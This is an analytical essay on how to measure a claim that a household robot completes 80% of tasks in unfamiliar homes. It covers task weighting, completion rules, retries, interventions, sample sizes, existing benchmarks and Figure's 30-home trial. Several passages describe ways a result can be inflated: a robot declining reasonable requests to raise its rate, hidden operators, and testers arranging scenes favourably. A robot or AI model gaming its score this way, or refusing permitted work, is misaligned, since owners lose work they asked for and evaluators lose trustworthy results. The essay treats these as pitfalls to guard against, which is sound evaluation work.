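A company that reports success in an "unfamiliar home" should say what was new to the robot there and what was not. It should answer at least six questions.

1. Did any training data come from this home? Data from other robots, video, and maps or photographs from a set-up visit all count.
2. Were the objects new examples of familiar kinds, such as another mug, or new kinds altogether?
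3. Had the model trained on the task, and what were the closest examples in its training data?
4. Who arranged the scene? A tester who picks the robot's starting position, clears the floor and closes the curtains has removed several kinds of novelty.
5. Were residents or pets moving around during the attempts?
6. Who chose the words of the instruction, and did the robot get one request for the whole chore or a series of steps?

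The third question is harder to answer than it looks. Physical Intelligence believed that π0.7 had no experience with the air-fryer task, but after much searching the company found two training episodes in which a robot had closed an air fryer, along with some related material in a public dataset. With datasets this large, "never seen" often means that nobody has found an example yet, so a tester should also report how thoroughly anyone searched the training data.

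The answers to these questions can change what a test result means. In the π0.5 tests the homes were new, but the model had trained on all four chores and the testers laid out the dishes and laundry. Wang's explanation at Hongqiao answers the first two questions by requiring a new place and new objects. Whoever runs the test must decide the other four, including whether a chore counts towards the 80% if the robot has practised it in a hundred other kitchens.

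## Which tasks count, and when a task is complete

Wang's definition sets a threshold of 80% of tasks but doesn't specify which tasks. To test a robot against it, someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts, and define when each one is complete. Any of these choices can put the same robot above or below 80%.

### Choosing the tasks

The easiest way to decide which tasks count is to fix a list in advance. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition built on a benchmark from Stanford University, does this for simulated robots. In 2026 the entrants' software had to carry out 100 household tasks from start to finish in seven simulated settings, most of them the size of a house. The results are easy to compare because everyone faces the same tasks. But developers can prepare for those tasks, and the organisers supply 200 demonstrations of each one.

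Whoever writes a fixed list of tasks can also strongly influence the result. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes the ninth-place entry, reports that its main model scored at least 75% on 13 of the tasks and zero on 8 others. A tester could pick tasks from the same 100 that make this model look nearly ready for the home, or only tasks on which it scores zero.

Another way to choose tasks is to let residents ask for whatever they want. This is closest to the scene Wang describes, but one household will ask for tea and another for help with a flat-pack wardrobe, so results from different homes aren't comparable. Residents also learn what the robot can't do and stop asking for it, which raises its success rate even though the robot is no better. A fair test would count only requests from the first days, before people have adapted.

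A tester could also sample chores in proportion to how much people do each one. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), an earlier version of the Stanford benchmark, did this with 100 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days. The distribution of these activities roughly matched that of all the survey activities that a computer could simulate.

In the survey's 2025 figures, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*, Americans aged 15 and over spend almost exactly two hours a day on household activities. Preparing food and drink takes 34 minutes of this, interior cleaning 20, laundry 10, and clearing up the kitchen 9. These averages include people who did none of the chore that day. On a given day, 62% of people prepare food or drink, 25% clear up the kitchen, 23% clean the interior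 and 16% do laundry. Laundry takes slightly more time than clearing up the kitchen, but people do it on fewer days.

These data have two weaknesses as a guide to what a robot should do. The survey counts only a person's main activity at any moment, so getting a glass of water while watching television is probably recorded as watching television, and the table has no separate line for fetching things, tidying or making beds, which are chores that Wang and robot developers often mention. The survey also records what people do now, not what they would hand over to a robot. Few parents would want a robot to bath their baby, yet physical care of children in the household takes 9 minutes a day, as much as clearing up the kitchen.

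To build the *BEHAVIOR-1K* benchmark, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people what they wanted robots to do for them. They collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow, then had 1,461 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, rate them on a ten-point scale. Each activity got 50 ratings. The average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with a mean of 5.16. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and playing games scored lowest. The benchmark's 1,000 activities are the 909 with the highest scores plus 91 from the earlier version.

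The ratings measure how much people want help with a chore, not how often they would ask for it. Someone may badly want a robot to scrub the bathtub but need it only once a week. The sample was also American and fairly young, and only 5.7% of respondents reported a disability, although Li and colleagues point out that people often expect disabled and older people to benefit from such robots.

The survey ratings are therefore good for choosing which chores belong on the list, but the time-use survey gives a better basis for deciding how much each chore should count.

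### How the weights change the score

The table below gives success rates for an imaginary robot. To get the robot's overall score, the tester multiplies each success rate by the chore's weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

| Chore | Success rate | Weight by minutes a day | Weight by requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 95% | 3 | 35 |
| Bed-making | 90% | 3 | 7 |
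| Tidying | 85% | 17 | 14 |
| Dishes | 80% | 9 | 14 |
| Laundry | 60% | 10 | 3 |
| Cooking | 40% | 34 | 7 |
| **Overall score** | **75% with equal weights** | **62%** | **84%** |

The minutes for dishes, laundry and cooking are American averages. The 20 minutes of interior cleaning are split between tidying and bed-making, and the figure for fetching is a guess. The weekly numbers of requests are also invented, for a household that wants something fetched five times a day and one meal cooked each day.

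Every column describes the same robot, which passes easily if each request counts once but fails badly if each minute of work counts equally, because most requests are quick errands and most of the minutes go to cooking. Wang speaks of the share of tasks a robot completes when told to, which is closer to counting requests. On that reading, the robot meets his threshold even though it fails to produce dinner on four evenings out of seven. An owner who bought it to save time would care more about the 62% it scores by minutes.

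*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, advises researchers who compare robots over several tasks to state the weight given to each task. Without the weights, a figure such as "84% of household tasks" can't be interpreted.

The tester also has to decide how big a task is. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University describes laundry as a whole chore: carrying the basket to the machine, sorting the clothes, taking them out, hanging them up, folding them and ironing them. Fung writes that no robot can yet do all of this reliably. Suppose a robot completes each of these six steps 90% of the time once it reaches that step. If each step is a task, its success rate is 90%. If laundry is one task, the rate is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A resident who says "do the laundry" has made one request, so the lower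 figure seems right.

### What "main" could exclude

The word "main" in Wang's October 2026 wording might exclude only rare jobs. That would make the definition only slightly easier to meet, because on a given day 3.0% of Americans do any repairs or decorating inside the home, and 2.3% do any outside.

Counting only main tasks might also exclude the jobs that are hardest for robots. If cooking doesn't count as a main task, the imaginary robot's score with equal weights rises from 75% to 82%, and it passes. But cooking is the biggest household chore by time and the most common in the American data. If "main" means the chores that take up the most time, cooking stays, fetching and bed-making drop out, and the same robot scores 66%.

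"Main" could even refer to the main part of each job, so a robot that washes the dishes but leaves the worktop wet would pass. Wang probably didn't mean anything that precise, since he left the word out again in November. The most natural reading is the ordinary chores that most households do in most weeks, and it would be odd to leave cooking out of those.

### What a spoken or written instruction demands

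In Wang's definition, a person tells the robot what to do. People leave a lot out, and the robot should fill some of the gaps by itself. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 ambiguous kitchen requests, each paired with a clear version and sorted by whether the missing information concerns the user's preferences, common sense or safety. Which tea the owner likes is a matter of preference, but a competent helper should know which bowl can safely go in the microwave.

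*CATWAY* (2026) tests whether a robot can tell clear requests from ambiguous and unsafe ones. For its ambiguous cases, it takes only the preference type from this collection, because that is the only type where the robot is expected to ask a question. It treats a request as ambiguous if the vague phrase fits two or more visible objects, the choice would change what the robot does, and a sensible assistant would ask. This rule also limits how often the robot asks, which is useful because a robot that asks about every cup while clearing a table leaves much of the work to its owner.

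Sometimes the information a robot needs isn't in the room, and it has to ask. In a test in *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asks a planning system for "the new juice we bought yesterday". The system has information about one juice in the kitchen and another in the bathroom, so it asks which one the user means. In another request, the user wants the coffee cups put back where they were originally. The system reached the goal when the user told it which kitchen the cups came from, but not when it got a fixed automatic reply. A robot that isn't allowed to ask during a test, or that gets useless answers, will fail at such tasks however well it handles objects.

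This matters especially for Wang's definition, because in an unfamiliar home the robot doesn't know anyone's preferences or habits. Even in his example of taking something to a certain journalist, the robot has to find out which person that is. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a system that asks a specific question and offers a short list of likely answers when an action or a place is unclear.

Other requests shouldn't be carried out as given. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) list eight kinds of request that a robot should question or decline, including requests to fetch a rubber duck when there is none, to bring "my favorite drink" when several are in view, to put a keyboard inside a cup, and to switch off a monitor that is already off. They gave 6,069 such requests, each with a still image of a scene, to AI models that plan robots' actions. The best model held back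 on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, held back on only 16.5%. Better prompting raised the Gemini model's rate to 93.6%.

So a better prompt can apparently solve much of the problem. However, the model should not have carried out any of the requests in this set, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. A household test needs to mix such requests with ordinary ones, as *CATWAY* does, to catch robots that refuse reasonable requests as well as those that carry out requests they shouldn't.

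### What counts as finishing

People watching the same robot can disagree about whether it has succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall three of them watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. It poured out the ice, hesitated for a few seconds, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two thought it had failed and the third thought it had succeeded. They recommend writing detailed criteria before the test and having someone who didn't write them do the scoring. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, still treats this as the field's reference procedure.

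Simulation benchmarks avoid arguments about whether a task is complete by writing the goal in formal logic. In BEHAVIOR-1K, ordinary people defined each activity as a set of conditions on objects, such as the food being cooked and on a plate. Borderline cases still caused trouble in the earlier version, where opening a window a crack changed it from "not open" to "open" and could complete the task. The newer version has separate tests for open and closed, and a barely open window passes neither.

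For real robots, *F4R* (2026) uses a stricter rule than many. The goal has to hold at the end of the attempt and remain stable after the robot lets go, so a stack of bowls that topples a second later is a failure. The judge watches videos without knowing which system is being tested, and unclear cases count as failures. *ETA* (2026) adds that an AI agent's report that it has finished does not prove success.

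**Partial credit** makes the largest difference in the published results. The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by the share of a task's goal conditions that are met at the end (*Evaluation and Rules*). *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 runner-up scored 61.5% under this rule on the organisers' private test but completed only 41.2% of the tasks. The 2025 winner scored 26.0% and completed 12.4% (*Challenge Leaderboard*).

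Partial-credit scores can't be converted into completion rates by a fixed formula. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another 2026 system averaged 70% with partial credit on both cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom, but completed the pie in seven of ten attempts and the bathroom in two of ten. Tidying involves many objects, so a robot can put most of them away and still leave the job unfinished. In principle, a robot could score 80% with partial credit without completing a single task.

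Partial credit is still useful to developers. In a pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one robot system succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake every time and mostly failed at picking it up afterwards, so an engineer can see what to fix. Graded scores also reveal a difference between two systems in fewer attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where 18 attempts were enough instead of 80. *Mind2Act World* (2026) offers a sensible compromise by reporting both partial and whole-task scores and giving full marks only when the whole task is done. For Wang's threshold, only the share of tasks completed in full should count.

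Retries can raise a score substantially. Gao, Gautam and colleagues warn that a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% on the first attempt. *ETA* describes a common scoring method that counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With three attempts, a robot that succeeds 42% of the time reaches 80%. Real robots gain less, because whatever caused the first failure is often still present.

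A robot that drops a sock and picks it up again has recovered by itself, as a person would, so it hasn't really had a retry in this sense. The score becomes misleading when someone resets the room and lets the robot start again, or when a company films five attempts and reports the best. The BEHAVIOR Challenge forbids entrants to assemble their results from the best runs.

Time limits matter because more time gives a robot more chances to correct its mistakes. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the limit was one and a half times the average human demonstration, down from twice the average in 2025. The average demonstration lasted just under six minutes, so a robot had nearly nine. But the people in the demonstrations were steering the simulated robot by remote control, which is almost certainly slower than doing the chore by hand, so the limit could be several times as long as a resident would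 take.

How long an owner will let a robot take depends on the chore. Americans who clear up the kitchen on a given day spend 35 minutes on it. Few owners would mind if a robot took three times as long while everyone was out, but they would mind waiting half an hour for a glass of water.

An **intervention** is any human help during an attempt, from a safety stop to remote control. *Rho* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robot arms, allows people to start each attempt in its physical tests, reset the scene between attempts and watch for danger, but not to steer or correct the robot during a scored attempt. The operator ends the attempt if the robot could damage itself or something nearby.

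This rule counts interrupted attempts as failures, which makes a robot look slightly worse than it is. *Mulligan* (2026) points out that operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so they sometimes interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. Counting assisted attempts as successes is a much more serious error, because a robot that needs rescuing can then appear fully independent. A video may not show an operator in another room, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues note that software which scores videos cannot detect help given off camera. A tester therefore needs to log every remote connection or cut the connection to any possible operator.

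Answering a robot's question doesn't count as helping it if only the resident knows the answer, such as which juice to bring, because that information is part of the request. Talking the robot through a recipe step by step, as Physical Intelligence's staff did with the air fryer, is an intervention.

**Damage and mess** may not affect a robot's score. Goal conditions describe the task's objects, so a robot can knock over a vase while putting every plate in the sink and still get full marks. In the pancake test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions separately from success, and one system hit something in 2 of 17 attempts. *SPECOLA* (2026) cites newer work that measures the gap between how often robots succeed and how often they succeed safely. Camera footage won't always show unsafe behavior, since a robot can grip something far too hard without leaving a visible mark.

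A robot can improve its score by declining tasks. If it accepts 50 of 100 reasonable requests and completes 40, it has completed 80% of the tasks it attempted but only 40% of those its owner requested. Wang's definition is about what the owner wants, so refusing a reasonable request has to count as a failure.

Together, these rules can make a large difference. Suppose residents make 100 reasonable requests, and the robot declines 10 and eventually finishes 72 of the other 90. Eight of those 72 tasks need a fresh start, another 6 need an operator, 5 more take far too long, and 3 others end with something broken or spilt.

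| Rule added | Tasks that count as complete | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the requests it declined | 72 of 90 | 80% |
| Count declined requests as failures | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Allow one attempt only | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| Allow no interventions | 58 of 100 | 58% |
| Set a time limit | 53 of 100 | 53% |
| Fail attempts that cause damage or mess | 50 of 100 | 50% |

A company could truthfully announce the first figure, and a customer could just as truthfully complain about the last.

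### A definition of a completed task

From here on, a task is *complete* if the robot does everything a resident asked for, in one attempt, without intervention, and within three times as long as an adult would need by hand. The robot must also leave no damage or new mess, and the result must still hold after the robot has let go and moved away.

The robot may correct its own mistakes during the attempt and ask for information that it could not reasonably find or work out. An attempt fails if the outcome is unclear or if the robot declines a safe and possible request. The 80% excludes requests that the robot should decline, such as putting a keyboard in a cup. These get a separate score, because otherwise a robot could make up for failed chores with correct refusals.

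The factor of three is a judgement, and a stricter tester might choose two. It allows a robot to work slowly while its owner is out, but not to take all afternoon to clear a table. The other conditions follow more directly from Wang's definition, since a robot that has to be restarted or needs a hidden operator hasn't carried out the instruction by itself.

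## How the two 80 percents could be measured

After deciding which attempts count as complete, a tester has to combine the results from many homes. The one-part and two-part forms of Wang's definition combine them differently, so a robot can meet one form and fail the other.

### Where the two forms disagree

Taken literally, the one-part form requires the robot to complete 80% of tasks in every home, which no sample of homes could prove. A practical test would use the robot's average over a sample. For the two-part form, the tester counts the homes in which the robot reaches 80%.

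Suppose three imaginary robots each attempt the same number of tasks in 30 homes.

| Robot | Tasks completed | Average | Homes at 80% or more | One-part form | Two-part form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% in 15 homes, 60% in 15 | 80% | 15 of 30 | Met | Not met |
| B | 80% in 24 homes, none in 6 | 64% | 24 of 30 | Not met | Met |
| C | 100% in 23 homes, 79% in 7 | 95% | 23 of 30 | Met | Not met |

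Robot B might be unable to cross a thick carpet, which would make it useless in six homes and adequate in the rest. Its 64% average is the lowest that can meet the two-part form (0.8 × 0.8). Robot C is by far the best of the three but fails the two-part form by one home.

These are extreme cases. A real robot's success rate probably varies more smoothly from home to home, and then the two-part form is usually harder to meet. It requires a success rate of at least 80% in the home that ranks a fifth of the way up from the worst, and a robot's average across homes is normally higher than its rate in that home. For example, suppose the share of homes with a success rate below *x* is *x*^7.2. About 20% of homes then fall below 80%, because 0.8^7.2 ≈ 0.2, so the robot only just meets the two-part form, even though its average is 7.2/8.2, or 88%.

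### How many attempts and how many homes

A robot's measured success rate differs by chance from its true rate, the share of tasks it would complete over unlimited attempts. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts. If a robot completes 85 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%, so the result doesn't show that the true rate is above 80%.

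To plan a large enough test, the tester first chooses how much risk of a wrong verdict to accept. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. A robot whose true rate is exactly 80% then has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a robot with some specified better rate has an 80% chance of passing. (This 80% has nothing to do with Wang's.) *artbin*, which describes software for planning medical trials, gives a general formula for the sample size. For a single success rate it becomes:

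*n* = [(*z*α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the threshold, *p*₁ is the robot's true rate, and the two *z* values for these risks are 1.645 and 0.842. For a robot with a true rate of 85%:

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 368

Showing that this robot exceeds 80% takes about 370 independent attempts, and it has to complete about 83.4% of them to pass. The number of attempts depends heavily on how far the robot's true rate is above 80%. A robot with a true rate of 90% needs only 83 attempts, but one at 82% needs about 2,400. The first robot to reach Wang's threshold will probably be only just above it, so confirming the result would take many attempts.

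In the two-part form, each home counts as a single pass or fail. If 90% of homes would truly pass, the same formula, with 0.80 and 0.90 as inputs, gives 83 as the number of homes the tester needs to show that more than 80% pass. This assumes that the tester judges every home without error, which would take unlimited attempts in each.

Real tests make far fewer. The American humanoid maker Figure published a test in September 2026 with 420 attempts in 30 homes that were new to the robot, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). That is an average of 14 attempts per home. To reach 80% in 14 attempts, a robot must succeed at least 12 times, since 11 successes is only 79%. If its true rate in that home is exactly 80%, the chance of this is:

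91 × 0.8¹² × 0.2² + 14 × 0.8¹³ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.45

A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80% in every home meets both forms of the definition, but in a test of this size it would appear to pass in only about 13 of 30 homes.

Better robots have the same problem to a lesser degree. A home where the robot's true success rate is 90% appears to pass 84% of the time. Suppose a robot's true rate is 90% in nine homes out of ten and 50% in the tenth. It comfortably meets the two-part form, but only about 76% of homes will appear to pass, so the tester will wrongly conclude that it failed.

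### Why attempts in one home are not independent

If a robot can't grip the drawer handles in a particular kitchen, it will fail at every task that involves those drawers. Five such failures contain little more information about homes in general than one does.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients from one clinic, and education researchers with students from one class. They correct for it with the *design effect*, the factor by which a study has to grow to make up for the lost information:

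*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In a robot test, *m* is the number of attempts per home and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same home. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups (here, homes). Every attempt counts in full if ρ is 0, but a whole home is worth only one attempt if ρ is 1, because all attempts there turn out the same way. The formula also works for yes-or-no results if every home gets the same number of attempts, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*.

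With 14 attempts per home and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. The 420 attempts in a test like Figure's then provide as much information as about 183 independent ones. For a robot with a true rate of 85%, the test would need about 850 attempts, spread over 61 homes, instead of 370 independent ones.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range. Homes could well differ more than seminar groups do. For a robot that averages 80%, a ρ of 0.1 means its true success rates in different homes have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Robot A in the table has a ρ of 0.25, which would raise the design effect to 4.25.

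More attempts in the same homes soon add little, because as *m* grows, the number of independent attempts that a test is worth approaches the number of homes divided by ρ. With 30 homes and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 300, so no number of attempts in those homes would be worth 370 independent ones. A test of the one-part form is therefore better with many homes and a few attempts in each. The two-part form also needs enough attempts in each home to judge that home fairly, so a test of both forms needs many homes and many attempts in each.

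Earlier tasks can also affect the results of later ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark for factory robots, notes that each job in a run depends on the state in which earlier jobs left the workplace. Similarly, a household robot that leaves a basket in the hallway may trip over it an hour later. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or correcting for the dependence, and warns that the usual corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs.

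### Independent tests that already exist

Several groups already test robot models that others built. Their experience is useful for testing Wang's definition, although none of them tests all of it.

The person who sets out the objects can change the result. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service in which developers control real robots over the internet on 30 tabletop tasks. It reports that the measured success rate had varied from 0% to 100% even with the same model, task and props. In an experiment comparing three kinds of tester, those who had built the model got better results than the others because they moved the objects, seemingly at random, towards positions where earlier attempts had succeeded.

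RoboChallenge now has testers adjust the scene until the camera view matches a reference picture. This makes results more repeatable, but every model faces nearly the same scenes rather than an unfamiliar home. Because developers run the models on their own computers, the organisers can't check which model is running or whether a person is secretly steering the robot.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) chose variety over repeatability in *RoboArena*. Evaluators at seven academic institutions invented their own tasks and tried two models on each, one after the other, without knowing which was which. A program then turned 612 such comparisons into a ranking. The ranking agreed better with an exhaustive test of all seven models than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did.

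A ranking can't show whether a robot has reached 80%, though. In the standard statistical model for such comparisons, the chance that model A beats model B is σ(θ_A − θ_B), where θ is a model's ability and σ converts any number into a probability. If both abilities rise by the same amount, the chance stays the same, so two excellent robots can produce the same record as two poor ones. RoboArena's evaluators also score each model's progress, but they can choose harder tasks as the robots get better. Atreya and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for ranking, but it would make an average of the progress scores hard to interpret.

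The largest such test is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covered 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts. Over 41 days, up to 30 full-time operators made 5,699 blind comparisons between pairs of models. The ranking method estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, β, and gives the model's chance of completing the task as σ(θ − β).

In principle, this method could be used for Wang's threshold. A model completes a task 80% of the time when its ability exceeds the task's difficulty by ln 4, or about 1.39. If someone estimated the difficulty of a representative set of chores, the model's rating could be used to predict the share it would complete. RoboColosseum's operators instead chose tasks based on what was available locally. Success fell from 30.7% on tasks they rated easy to 0.4% on those they rated hardest, so the average depends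 heavily on which tasks they chose. The results for Unitree's G1 humanoid come from a separate part of the study, in which each model first trained on 100 demonstrations per task recorded at the test site.

Testing a robot in unfamiliar rooms is much cheaper in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general AI models control a simulated G1. Each model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then scored on the same tasks in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

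The evaluation company Playground applies an 80% threshold to tasks instead of homes. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best robot model succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. This is a useful measure of reliability, but it doesn't measure how results vary from home to home.

| Test | Run by | Main result | What it lacks for Wang's definition |
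|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | Dexmal and Hugging Face | Success rate and partial credit on 30 fixed tasks | Unfamiliar settings, undisclosed tasks, proof of which model ran |
| RoboArena | Seven academic institutions | Ranking | An absolute threshold, whole-house chores, humanoids |
| RoboColosseum | National University of Singapore, Hugging Face and partners | Ranking, plus success rates after training | A representative set of chores, a humanoid in unfamiliar settings |
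| BEHAVIOR Challenge | Organisers of a competition based on a Stanford benchmark | Partial credit on 100 simulated chores | Real homes, undisclosed tasks |
| Artificial Analysis' simulated test | Artificial Analysis | Score on ten tasks in new scenes | Real homes, unpractised tasks |

Statisticians have also worked on reducing the number of attempts needed, mostly for comparing two models. Gao, Gautam and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 independent attempts per model to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. But *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests on real robots are often limited to 10 to 60 attempts.

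Their method lets the tester check the evidence after every pair of attempts and stop as soon as there is enough. It works like a series of bets that the new model is better than the old one. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each pair by 1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old models' scores and ξ is the size of the bet. If the new model is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the stake reaches 20, the tester can stop and declare the new model better. The method needed up to 70% fewer attempts than standard methods with a fixed sample size. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a related method for attempts scored only as success or failure.

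Both methods test whether one robot is better than another, not whether either one exceeds 80%. But the betting method is easy to adapt. If the tester replaces *r*₀ with 0.8 and uses the share of tasks completed in a whole home as *r*₁, the method tests whether the robot's average across homes exceeds Wang's threshold. Each home then counts once, so correlation between attempts in the same home does not invalidate the test.

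### A protocol for Wang's definition

The closest existing model for a home test is one run by Figure. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them beforehand. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects hadn't appeared in the data for the tasks. Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention as a failure. These are good rules, but the company chose the three tasks, had trained the robot on all of them elsewhere, and judged its own product.

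A test of Wang's definition needs an independent referee, such as a university or a standards body, with no financial interest in the outcome. The robot maker could pay the referee a fee in advance that doesn't depend on the result. The referee should publish the number of homes, the weights of the chores and the pass marks before the first attempt. The referee's staff should set out any objects, since RoboChallenge found that developers place them too favourably.

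**The homes** should be a random sample of occupied homes in several cities, with the residents' belongings left in place. The referee shouldn't leave out homes with steep stairs or thick carpets, because robot owners have those too. The company should get no addresses, maps or photographs in advance. Wang's "unfamiliar settings" include more than homes, but "80% of settings" has no clear meaning unless someone lists the settings, so this test is limited to homes, the example he gives most often.

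The tasks should stay hidden until the test begins. The robot could get 20 tasks in each home, with the same mix of chores in every home, weighted by how often households would ask for each. The referee would draw 15 from a secret pool, and the residents would choose the other five and phrase all 20 in their own words. After the test, the referee would publish the used tasks and replace them for the next test.

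Skilled people should also attempt some of the tasks by remote control, as in Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, to help show whether the hardware or the model caused a failure. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real-world tasks, uses operators with more than 1,500 hours of experience for comparison. Tasks that the operators can't do should stay in the test, because the owner would still want them done.

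**The model** should be a single fixed version for all tasks and homes. The company would hand it over before the test or run it on servers that the referee monitors. The robot could remember what it learns within a home, but the referee would erase that memory before the next home.

The test should use ordinary robots taken from stock. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested its models on two robots that had supplied no training data, because even robots of the same model differ in hardware and calibration.

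Blind scoring is difficult when every video shows the same company's robot. The referee could add about 200 attempts in which the robot runs an older model, so that scorers don't know which version they are watching. Two people would score each attempt separately, and a third would settle disagreements.

The referee should also publish every attempt, including failed and cancelled ones, with the residents' consent and faces blurred. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that RoboColosseum's partners plan to release all of their recordings, including failures. The result for each home matters as much as the average, because readers could use it to check both forms of the definition.

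### How large the test would be

With 100 homes and 20 tasks in each, the test would score 2,000 attempts. If ρ, the correlation between results in the same home, is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the attempts carry as much information as about 690 independent ones. This is enough to show that a robot with a true success rate of about 84% exceeds 80% on average. The pass mark would be about 82.5%.

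For the two-part form, a home would pass if the robot completed at least 16 of its 20 tasks, and the robot would pass if at least 87 of the 100 homes did. If the robot's true success rate is 95% in nine homes out of ten and 50% in the tenth, it has about an 86% chance of passing. If the rate in the good homes is only 90%, its chance is slightly below half, because too many good homes fail by bad luck. The referee could reduce this problem by testing more tasks per home, but the test would cost more.

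The time and labour needed depend mainly on how long the chores take. If an attempt averages an hour, including preparation and clearing up, the 2,200 attempts need 2,200 robot-hours. Ten robots working eight hours a day could finish in about six weeks. With two people beside each robot, the test would take 550 working days of labour, not counting the scoring. The hour is a guess, and a test with a lot of cooking would take longer. RoboColosseum used up to 1,230 operator-days (30 operators for 41 days), so a test of this size is realistic.

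Simulation could reduce the number of real attempts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated attempts with a few real ones, and corrects for the simulator's errors by comparing matched pairs of real and simulated attempts. In one experiment, real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.70, and the method cut the variance of the estimate by about half, so 60 real attempts gave the precision of roughly 115. In another, the correlation was close to zero and the variance doubled. The method also needs a digital copy of every test home, so it probably wouldn't save much work here.

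A better way to save money is to stop early when a robot is clearly not good enough. After the first 20 homes and 400 attempts, the referee could end the test for any robot scoring below about 74%, because a robot good enough to pass would rarely score that low by chance. This rule can't help a bad robot pass, so the final pass marks could stay the same. The maker of a weak robot would then pay for only about a fifth of the full test.

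## How close tested robots have come

Figure ran the closest thing so far to a test of Wang's definition in September 2026, when it put humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots succeeded in 56% of their attempts at three chores. That same month, researchers began letting GPT-6 Astra control robots directly. General-purpose models like it can act on a much wider range of requests than most robot models, but they are slow and handle objects clumsily.

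### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure released Helix 2.5, the model it used in the trial, on 17 September 2026. In posts on X that day, the company's founder, Adcock (2026), called generalisation the "holy grail for robotics" and published about four hours of video from the homes.

The robots made 140 attempts at each chore, and Figure counted only those completed in full without safety interventions. 박 (2026) summarises the rules in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with one minute per toy. For laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket, with three minutes per towel. To make a bed, it had to bring two pillows and both top corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat, with one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

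Figure also tested a version of the model that had skipped pretraining on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour.

| Chore | With Index pretraining | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| **All three** | **237 of 420 (56%)** | **35 of 420 (8%)** |

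Figure's text gives 9% for the last figure, but as 박 points out, the counts in its chart work out at 8.3%.

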